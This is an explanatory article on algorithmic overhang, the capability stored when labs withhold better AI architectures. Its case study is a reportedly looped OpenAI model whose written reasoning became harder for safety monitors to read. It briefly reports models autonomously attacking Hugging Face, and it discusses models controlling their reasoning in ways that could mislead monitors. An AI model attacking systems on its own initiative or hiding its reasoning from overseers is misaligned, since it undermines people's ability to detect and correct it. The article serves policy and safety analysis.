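# Algorithmic overhang from withholding better AI architectures

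## What is stored when a better AI architecture is withheld

Algorithmic overhang is AI capability that developers could gain quickly by using better model designs they already know about but aren't using. Some researchers want developers to hold back known design improvements until methods for checking and controlling AI systems catch up. Critics answer that the unused improvements pile up, and that developers will adopt them all at once when the restriction ends.

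Suppose a laboratory finds a design that matches its current model with a third of the computing, but a rule or its own promise keeps it from training a full-size model with that design. It keeps using the old design until the restriction ends two years later. The new design's value by then depends largely on what exactly the restriction forbade. It may be worth the same as when it was discovered, much more if other shelved ideas have added to it or the lab owns more chips, or less if somebody has found a permitted way to get the same gain.

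### Architecture, algorithmic progress and effective compute

A model's architecture is the design of its computation, meaning which layers it has and how information flows between them. It does not include the model's size, training data or training budget. The transformer, which today's language models use, is an architecture, and so is the older LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time.

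Algorithmic progress is a wider term that covers any improvement in architecture or training method that gives the same capability for less compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs, counted in FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the switch from LSTM to transformer as an algorithmic change, along with much smaller changes such as a new schedule for how fast a model learns during training.

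To put better algorithms and more chips on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a reference recipe. E is then the raw compute a developer would have needed for the same performance without any algorithmic innovation, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it. Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the notion to work on computer vision from 2020 and 2022.

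Suppose the lab trains with C = 10²⁵ FLOP, and set A = 1 for its present recipe, so that E = 10²⁵. The new architecture needs a third of the compute for the same result. That makes A = 3, and the same chips would give E = 3 × 10²⁵. The stored gain, meaning the factor by which effective compute would rise if the lab adopted what it has withheld, is 3. Now let the lab's compute grow tenfold while the rule is in force. E climbs to 10²⁶ under the rule and goes to 3 × 10²⁶ when the rule ends. The jump is still threefold, since the lab was using its extra chips all along. Had its researchers found a second forbidden improvement in the meantime, worth a factor of 2, the jump could be as much as sixfold. (Probably somewhat less: when Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total fell well short of the product of the separate gains.)

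A rule that also froze C at 10²⁵ would leave the lab with unused chips as well as an unused design. Lifting both limits together would multiply E by 30, even without the second improvement. Capability held back because chips or training budget go unused is a compute overhang, and it multiplies with the algorithmic overhang.

One can also read A as a reduction in the number of chips that a given capability requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. At the commonly estimated rate of algorithmic progress, it would take about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who look for forbidden training by watching large clusters of chips can therefore miss a violator who uses a shelved design, because the violator's cluster can be smaller than the size they watch for.

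So far A has been a fixed number, but for some improvements it depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm trained with compute C/f(C) matches the old one trained with C. As compute grew, f hardly changed for the post-2017 transformer tweaks they tested, but it rose for the switch from LSTM to transformer. In experiments on small models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance threshold and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that takes more compute to reach. They extrapolate a gain of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets.

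Such a change is a scale-dependent improvement, which means its benefit grows with training compute, so small experiments understate it. A withheld design of this sort becomes more valuable over time if compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm that is worth a factor of 3 if discovered today and a factor of 100 if discovered later, when training runs are far larger. Nobody has measured the factor of 100, but the threefold jump in the worked example above is reliable only for improvements that do not depend on scale.

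Withholding better architectures could hold back only part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, attributes a large part of that progress to better training data, which a rule about architectures would not affect. Distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a large one, also shows up as a big efficiency gain. But it only reproduces what the large model could already do with less compute, so it adds little to a jump in frontier capabilities.

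### Three restrictions and what each one stores

A research ban stops people from looking for new designs. Designs known when the ban began stay known, but nobody holds any newer ones, so researchers still have to discover them after the ban ends. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues for something close to such a ban. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks very small.

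What a research ban stores depends on whether training runs keep growing. If they stop growing, Forethought expects much less algorithmic progress than past rates suggest, and so less need for a ban. If they keep growing, the undiscovered scale-dependent improvements become more valuable and easier to find by accident. In Forethought's example, nobody has invented the transformer by 2026, but even a badly built one tried that year would beat an LSTM so clearly that no one could miss it.

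A training cap allows small experiments and forbids large runs. Of the three restrictions, this one most obviously builds up a stock of unused ideas, though their quality is unknown. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts the transformer, which improved training efficiency by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, with multi-query attention, a later modification that didn't improve it at all. Some changes that help large models do nothing for small ones, or make them worse. The opposite is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab under a training cap would thus have a list of candidates without knowing which of them work at large scale, and it would need time and chips to find out after the cap ended.

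In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that a lab forbidden from doing large training runs would accumulate unused algorithmic improvements faster by moving its researchers to other work. He argues that people who scale up training runs cannot easily switch to finding efficiencies, and that a lab that could have been making more algorithmic progress would presumably have been making it already.

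A use ban lets developers train the new model but not deploy it or use it to build its successor. The ban therefore stores a finished model, tested at full size, that can be released almost immediately. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted a very mild version. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The wait applies whatever the model's architecture, and very little accumulates in two weeks. More would accumulate under a use ban of several years because, as Stein-Perlman points out, labs that stop only deployment can keep learning from training how to make more powerful models.

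A use ban helps safety research more than a research ban does, but it also leaves more usable stock behind. Under a use ban, safety researchers can examine the model they are worried about if the lab shares it with them, whereas a research ban gives them nothing new to examine.

### How the word "overhang" changed its meaning

In its older sense, "overhang" meant that the hardware was already there but an insight was missing, and it had nothing to do with restrictions. In *Hard takeoff*, a December 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that computing hardware had run far ahead of AI theory, so that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt."

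Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman turned this into an argument about timing, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for extra copies. Further growth will then have to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is already good enough for human-level AI. When the software breakthrough comes, developers will have computing power to spare and can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that a late breakthrough would be more abrupt than an early one. Their suggested remedies included removing the limits on software sooner, which is roughly the reverse of withholding an architecture. Sandberg also raised the idea of deliberately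 slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, but doubted that anyone would want to.

The phrase spread with that meaning. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, warning of "a massive hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Computing overhang* describes much the same situation, in which new algorithms suddenly use existing machines far more efficiently.

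"Overhang" acquired a second sense when people began to propose pauses in AI training. They worried that a cap on training runs would leave compute unused while chips kept improving, and that developers would scale up in one step once the cap was lifted. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for precedents in other fields, and separates progress in a technology's design from progress in an important input, such as engines for vehicles or chips for AI. Having two senses caused confusion. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman complained that researchers were using several definitions and that friends he asked gave different answers. He advised people to define the term each time or drop it.

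In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman gives a useful definition of the size of an overhang as how far the leading labs could raise the capabilities of their systems in a short time if they wanted to and were allowed to. He had training compute chiefly in mind and suggested measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of it. The definition also covers withheld architectures if effective compute is used instead of physical compute. He also described two simple models in which progress after a restriction either returns to the level it would have reached anyway (catch-up) or continues at the old rate from where it stopped (resumption). He expects something between the two. A restriction leads to unusually fast progress later only if developers can catch up and the restriction either ends suddenly or is evaded by somebody.

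"Algorithmic overhang" has a muddled past of its own. The writer of *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* meant by it that hardware was ahead of algorithms, which is the older hardware overhang under a new name. A commenter objected that one could justify either term but not both, and the writer agreed that "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms" was what the post had meant. The sense used here runs the other way: the algorithms exist, and developers are not using them. (Commentators in 2026 also apply the word to products and users that lag behind the models, as OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) does with its "capability overhang" and Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, does in discussing the business problems of the leading labs.)

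### Why anyone would hold an architecture back

The reason to withhold an architecture that gives more capability for the same money is that safety methods are partly fitted to the models on which researchers developed them. Overseers of current systems rely a good deal on chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which a model's written reasoning lets them detect what it is doing. This works best when the architecture forces the model to write out long reasoning. A design that does more of the reasoning internally could score higher but be harder to oversee. Recurrent depth, an architecture that passes information through the same layers several times before producing each word, raises this concern. Tools that read a model's internal activity may not work on a new architecture either, because they are fitted to a particular arrangement of layers. A new architecture may be perfectly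 safe, but until somebody repeats the safety tests on it, the old results are weak evidence about it.

Revalidating safety methods for each new architecture is slow but possible with human designers, because major changes of architecture have been rare. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, could change that. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report in which Anthropic warned that within two years AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors, with people less and less involved. New designs could then arrive faster than anyone can revalidate the safety methods, and there might be no engineers who know why a design looks the way it does. If developers also use existing models to check the new ones, an undetected fault in one generation can pass to the next.

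In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Withholding an architecture is a narrow form of capability restraint, meant to give safety progress time to catch up.

Critics argue that withholding a better architecture stores up gains that would otherwise arrive gradually, and that releasing them suddenly would leave society less time to react. Defenders argue that the extra time for safety research, while models still have designs that people know how to test, outweighs the harm from a sudden jump. Who is right depends on how large the stored gain is, how quickly developers could turn it into working systems, and how it is released. If the restriction expires or is repealed, every developer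 who knows the design may use it openly. A violation can also end the restriction in practice while it is still in force, and then whoever broke it benefits first.

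## The dispute over recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra model

Recurrent depth is an architecture that some safety researchers wanted developers to avoid because it could make a model's reasoning harder to read. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, OpenAI used it in Astra, which the company released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra.

### How a looped transformer works

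A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has its own parameters and changes each vector a little, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

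A looped transformer uses some of its layers several times before it picks a token. In one common arrangement, a few opening layers P turn the text x into a representation e, a middle block R runs r times, and a few closing layers C produce the next token:

e = P(x)

sᵢ₊₁ = R(e, sᵢ), repeated r times

next token = C(sᵣ)

The block R has the same parameters on every pass, but the state s changes, so the second pass continues from the result of the first. R also receives e each time, which helps keep the calculation tied to the original text.

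Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, 30 billion of them in the looped block. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations each time the model uses a parameter, so a token takes about 80 billion operations if the block runs once. If the block runs twice, a token takes about 2 × (10 + 2 × 30) = 140 billion operations, the same as in an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters. The second run multiplies the computation per token by 1.75 but requires no more memory for parameters.

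Running layers twice takes more computing power than running them once, so looping saves computing power only if a small looped model can replace a bigger one, or if the model reaches its answer in fewer written steps. Press accounts, including Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, nonetheless tend to describe looping as a way to save computing power.

Recurrent depth also makes training more expensive, because every token of training data needs extra passes. A fixed budget therefore covers less data. Error signals must also travel backwards through each pass, which requires memory for all the intermediate results. These signals can grow too large or shrink toward zero as they go through the same block repeatedly.

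### Why looping could hide reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, intermediate results move only from lower layers to higher ones. When processing a token, each layer can use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but only in the layers below. The model can return a result from the top layer to the bottom only by writing it as a token, so it must write out intermediate results for any calculation that has more consecutive steps than the model has layers.

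A model with 100 layers has to write at least five intermediate tokens before it can answer a problem that needs 600 layer-steps in sequence. If looping doubles its depth to 200, the minimum falls to two. Real problems don't divide this neatly, and models write far more than the minimum, but extra depth does reduce how much they have to write.

Neuralese is reasoning in internal vectors instead of text. In full neuralese, the extreme case, a model would pass its vectors directly from one step of reasoning to the next and could go on indefinitely without writing anything. Developers might want this because text carries less information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a vector holds thousands of numbers. A looped transformer with two or three passes is far from full neuralese, since it still has to write a token after the last pass, but the worry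 is that a developer can raise the number of passes.

Safety researchers had warned about this kind of change a year earlier. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect overseers' ability to read a model's reasoning. They argued that written reasoning is informative because models need to write down their steps on hard problems and tend to do so anyway on easier ones. Looping weakens the need to write steps down, while the tendency to do so depends more on training. The paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

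### Eight years from the first paper to a frontier model

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced a looped model, the Universal Transformer, in 2018, a year after the original transformer. It applied one shared block repeatedly and could vary the number of passes for each token. It did better than the ordinary transformer on several algorithmic tasks and slightly better on English–German translation.

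Leading developers nevertheless spent the following years building bigger models without loops. One likely reason is that a new layer takes about as much computation as another pass through an old one, but also adds parameters that can store facts.

Interest revived in 2025, when Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, four of them in a loop. With 32 passes through the loop, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. To limit the compute needed for training, they varied the number of passes at random and sent error signals back through only the last eight. Extra passes improved the model's scores on reasoning tests without adding parameters.

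Later that year, researchers from ByteDance and several universities released Ouro, a pair of looped models that make four passes. The group reported that the larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Their experiments suggested that looping helps a model combine facts but not store more of them.

Ouro's apparent gain of more than fourfold is mostly a saving in memory. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much compute as one pass through 10 billion. The stored gain is defined in terms of effective compute, and by that measure Ouro's advantage over a 12-billion-parameter model is small. Nobody can tell from models this size whether the advantage would grow with scale.

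Both groups published their models' weights, so anyone could download and study a working looped transformer well before Astra.

### The reaction in September 2026

The Information published its story on 1 September, two days before Astra's release. Its anonymous source said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, and that this would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their reasoning. The Information added that this limitation wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. It was more concerned about developers who might push the technique much further.

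The timing was bad for OpenAI because in July several of its models had attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators had worked out what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in one such investigation, wrote that the new design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes the rest of Greenblatt's argument, which accepted that the amount of looping seemed limited but saw a greater danger that OpenAI would keep increasing it until its models reasoned almost entirely in internal vectors.

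Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, at first responded with a string of swear words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story came out, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4." GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in a single step. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning, but notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence.

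The reply calmed several critics. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to secure agreement on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, had earlier called the news "very bad if true" but now described the change as a minor increase in hidden depth.

Outsiders can't turn Pachocki's ratio into a depth, though, because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. They also don't know how deep Astra's immediate predecessor was. If it was shallower than GPT-4, the increase from that model to Astra could be more than twofold.

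One researcher quoted in the LessWrong commentary, xuan, thought people were overreacting because looped transformers had been around for years and a modest loop does much the same as stacking more layers. This seems right about Astra. If OpenAI had doubled the depth by adding ordinary layers, hardly anyone would have talked about red lines. But ordinary layers add parameters that developers must store and serve, which discourages them from making a model ten times deeper. Extra passes through a loop require more computation but no more parameters. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and extending it.

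### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. Monitors that saw only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

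Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, often very little or none. When it wrote at length, the decline mostly disappeared, except in a few settings, including tests of destructive actions.

Astra could also do far more than earlier models with written reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that, in this mode, it could complete tasks about ten times as long, measured by the time they take humans. Astra was also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules, such as alternating capital and small letters, over about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside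 innocent-looking text.

Whether looping caused any of this is still in dispute. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. There is good evidence for this, because controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards while its architecture stays the same. That statement covers only controllability, but Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and lead author of the 2025 paper, have gone further and said that architecture changes did not cause the fall in monitorability as a whole.

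Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought. Shorter reasoning is weak evidence of looping, because looping does not itself prevent a model from writing pages of reasoning, and a developer can train an ordinary model to be brief by rewarding short answers.

Astra's jump in ability without written reasoning is harder to dismiss, because extra depth should improve that ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that a model with Astra's general capabilities would reach a task length of five to nine minutes in the UK institute's test, but the measured length was about 30 minutes. Something else must have contributed, and looping is an obvious candidate. However, the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the result.

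OpenAI returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does lower perplexity, meaning that the base model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase controllability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, counts looping among the architectural changes that improve reasoning without written steps.

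Looping probably made Astra somewhat less dependent on written reasoning, though by an unknown amount. The perplexity finding matters more for anyone who wants to withhold architectures, because developers lower perplexity with every generation of models, with or without loops. A rule against recurrent depth would therefore only have slowed the loss of monitorability.

### How much better Astra is, and why

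The largest gain in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release announcement, is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 99.9%. Other gains were much smaller:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (recent software flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
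| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (mixed tasks) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The two models differ in much more than their layers, so the top row does not show what a withheld architecture is worth. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it trained the model specifically for professional software. Raschka mentions reports that the company bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which would help explain why Astra is so good at operating a computer.

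Another problem with the ARC-AGI-3 comparison is that some of the improvement may come from changes to two settings. OpenAI made these changes by running Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to a task. OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target the benchmark.

Isolating the effect of looping would require training the same model with and without the loop, on the same data and with the same compute. Estimating how much looping adds to the overhang would also require measuring how much more compute the unlooped model needs to match the looped one, because percentage scores alone don't show this.

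### What withholding would have meant

By 2026 nobody could have kept recurrent depth secret. The basic idea had been public for eight years, and researchers at every leading laboratory could download Huginn or Ouro. Only OpenAI had experience making the design work in a frontier model. It was also the only company that knew the effort was worthwhile, until a single news story leaked that fact. Any company that already trains frontier models could try recurrent depth in its next one without special chips or data.

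The overhang from a restriction would have depended on its form. A research ban imposed in 2026 would have come too late to keep the design from anyone. A training cap would have left laboratories with encouraging results from models of a few billion parameters, but no proof that the results hold at a hundred times that size. Under a use ban, OpenAI would have had a finished Astra ready to release when the ban ended, and safety researchers could have used the delay to find out how much of the model's reasoning the loop hides.

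A narrower rule against looping alone would have created a much smaller overhang. OpenAI could have trained Astra in an ordinary architecture with the same data and reinforcement learning, so only the improvement from looping would have been withheld. That improvement may well be modest, since Astra's depth is at most twice that of GPT-4 and Ouro's gain is mostly in memory.

OpenAI apparently knows how to loop a frontier model but has chosen to loop it only a little, which is already a form of voluntary withholding. If deeper loops give much better models, the unused depth is an algorithmic overhang, and OpenAI is probably closest to being able to use it. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether such restraint can last once competitors see an advantage in going deeper. OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its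 models are aligned, but the system card does not quantify the limit.

Outsiders still have little information about Astra's architecture. Pachocki promised in September to share more, but in December draganover still described the model as "reportedly" looped. The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* suggests that interest in new reasoning methods extends beyond OpenAI, though it does not show that a rival has put recurrent depth into a frontier model.

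## The case that withholding architectures makes a sudden jump more likely

Critics expect a restriction on better architectures to end in one large rise in capability where there would otherwise have been several small ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. Better architectures keep accumulating while a rule or promise bars developers from using them.
2. The bar will not last.
3. When it ends, developers adopt the stored improvements together.
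4. A sudden rise in capability is more dangerous than the same rise spread over time.

The first three premises predict a jump, and they adapt AI Impacts' condition for fast progress after a limit on training compute. Better architectures could plausibly accumulate under a training cap or a use ban, but much less plausibly under a research ban. Most current proposals are temporary by design. For example, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the 2026 open letter on slowing automated AI research, as envisioning a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. It is less certain that the accumulated architectures would be adopted together, and *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no precedent for that.

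The fourth premise makes the forecast an objection. Without it, critics would have shown only that progress will be uneven.

### Why one large rise is more dangerous than several small ones

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, defended this premise in 2023 while arguing against a pause in AI development. In Belrose's view, developers make AI safe through a feedback loop in which they build a system, observe how it behaves, correct it and build the next one. People rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so it matters how often developers can repeat the loop and how much changes between rounds.

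Suppose researchers find a new design every six months, each worth a factor of 1.5 in effective compute. A lab that adopts each one as it arrives builds four models in two years. Testers get four chances to find faults, and each time they can use the previous model, already checked, to help examine a slightly more capable one. If the lab has to wait two years and then adopts all four designs at once, effective compute rises by a factor of up to 1.5⁴, or about 5. Capability ends at the same level, but testers get only one chance to find faults, and the best model they have already checked may have as little as a fifth of the new model's effective compute.

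Belrose thinks such fast rises account for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, and that even a partial jump adds to the danger. People who disagree about most other things agree that jumps are dangerous. Nate Soares, who runs the very pessimistic Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares advanced AI to a space probe that engineers can't repair after launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants as few situations as possible in which developers must get things right the first time. But Soares also wants an international halt to AI development, so one can accept that jumps are dangerous and still favour restrictions.

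Belrose argues that a pause also damages the feedback loop while it lasts, because safety researchers can test their ideas only on old models. Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general-purpose system to study and produced mostly theory that was of little use later. Those years are a poor guide to the effects of withholding architectures, because researchers today have very capable models to study and, if the rule does not limit compute, will get bigger ones of the old design every year.

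Belrose's comparison also assumes that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. That was reasonable in 2023, when the main way to improve a model was to add compute and each doubling produced a smaller gain, but it is less safe now. Zvi quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who expects fully automated AI research to produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Hammond may be far too confident about the speed. But if unrestricted progress will be abrupt too, the danger of sudden jumps is also a reason to slow progress down.

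Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), shows in more detail how a jump could defeat a developer's precautions. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. This lets a developer prepare only for capabilities that might appear within the next few steps of scaling. The developer can, for example, harden the sandboxes in which models run before any model can copy its own weights out. If capabilities jump past that range, the defences won't be ready, and no developer has the resources to prepare for every possible jump.

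The plan can still work despite sudden improvements if three conditions hold. First, a model must not go from incapable to reliable at a task in a single step, because the worst harms involve complex plans that an unreliable model would fail to carry out. Second, sudden improvements must be rare enough for developers to handle each one with emergency work. Third, each improvement must be confined to a narrow skill, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing usually still lacks other skills it would need to do serious damage.

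Ending an architecture restriction would probably satisfy the condition on frequency, since it happens once. It would probably violate the condition on breadth, because a better architecture improves the base model and therefore most of what developers build on it. Whether the step is too large depends on the stored gain. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from chance to above 90% in one step, and the two examples they describe came with about ten times as much training compute or more. Such leaps are therefore a bigger worry if the stored gain is tenfold than if it is twofold or threefold.

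Shah and colleagues think large jumps are unlikely in general, partly because thousands of researchers work on separate parts of the problem. Bottlenecks elsewhere soon limit a breakthrough in one part, and independent gains arrive at different times, which smooths overall progress. But this smoothing only happens if developers use improvements as they find them. Under a restriction, developers would still make discoveries at different times but adopt them together. Shah and colleagues also allow that a discontinuous improvement could happen without any restriction, if a radically different training technique followed its own scaling curve, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM.

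One part of DeepMind's account helps defenders of withholding. Shah and colleagues measure jumps against the inputs to AI progress and assume nothing about how much calendar time it takes. They can tolerate very fast progress from automated research because the same AI labour can work on safety. When withholding lapses, capability rises without a matching rise in safety work, unless researchers did that work beforehand. A ban on use lets researchers prepare with the finished model, and a cap on training at least lets them prepare with small versions. A lab that used the time well would still face a jump, but its safety team would know a good deal about what was coming.

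### What grows while the design sits unused

Most versions of the overhang argument are about chips. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. If a restriction covers only architecture, new chips enlarge the jump only when the withheld improvement is scale-dependent, but they do raise its starting point. A threefold jump from 10²⁶ FLOP ends at a more dangerous level than a threefold jump from 10²⁵. A larger cluster also finishes the first training run on the new design sooner.

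Labs also collect data and build training environments, which are simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. They can use both with the old architecture. But some environments may be too hard for the old architecture to learn much from, and those would become useful only when labs switched to the new one.

The software around models has become more important since the overhang debate began. Thompson argues that changes to Claude Code, the harness that lets the model act on a programmer's files, made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 compelling in late 2025. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Thompson that the company now runs models from several developers in one harness and rotates between them. A lab that releases a model after a long restriction could plug it into tools that customers already use and that have access to their files and accounts. Society would have less time to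 adjust than if someone had to build those tools first.

Developers can enlarge the jump more directly if they decide that bigger runs on the old design are not worth the money and save it instead. Suppose a lab has been spending half of what it could afford on training, and the withheld design would triple its effective compute. When the restriction ends, the lab doubles its training budget and adopts the design, so effective compute rises sixfold. The unspent half of the budget was a compute overhang, even though no rule limited compute. If the old models sell well, the lab can afford an even larger first run.

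In a 2026 working paper on when to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists overhang among fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If work on hardware and algorithms continues during the pause, lifting it could release a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang", and people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. They would miss less of that chance if labs withheld only better architectures, because the labs would keep releasing models of the old design. Bostrom also describes a more extreme possibility, in which the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control who has one. Better architectures would let dangerous models run on consumer hardware sooner.

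### Ideas can be copied and chips cannot

A cap on training compute partly limits the overhang it creates. Labs that can't use more chips for training have less reason to buy them, so manufacturers may build fewer. Withholding an efficient design doesn't reduce demand for chips in this way. It may even raise demand, because if the design would cut compute use to a third, a lab without it needs three times as much compute to train the same model. A withheld design also costs almost nothing to keep, and unlike unused chips, which lose value every year, it will still be useful when the restriction ends unless someone has found a better one.

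Restricting the leading labs might even attract new people to architecture research. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a conversation published in 2026, antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, argues that research on better designs needs little compute, but few outsiders do it commercially because they expect the frontier labs to find them first. In antra's view, a restriction on those labs would make the research worth trying, and the work would scatter to places regulators cannot see. antra offers no figures, and small groups would still struggle to find out which designs work at large scale. If the argument is right, though, the stored gain could grow faster under a restriction than without one.

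Copying also changes which developers advance suddenly when the restriction ends. Lifting a compute cap helps the developers with the most chips the most. A published architecture is available to everyone at once, including developers with too few chips to benefit from lifting a cap. Several labs could therefore release much stronger models within the same few months and learn little from each other's mistakes, whereas if one lab moved first, the others could see what happened.

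Architectures are also harder to release gradually than compute. A regulator can raise a compute threshold in small steps, but a model usually either has a new design or doesn't. Recurrent depth is an exception, since developers can be allowed two passes through the loop first and four later. A regulator with a stock of designs could also approve them one at a time. Belrose doubts that politics would produce a carefully planned phase-out and points out that even a gradual one speeds up progress. If a regulator spreads two years of stored designs over the following year, and researchers keep finding new ones at the old rate, labs will adopt three years' worth of improvements in that year.

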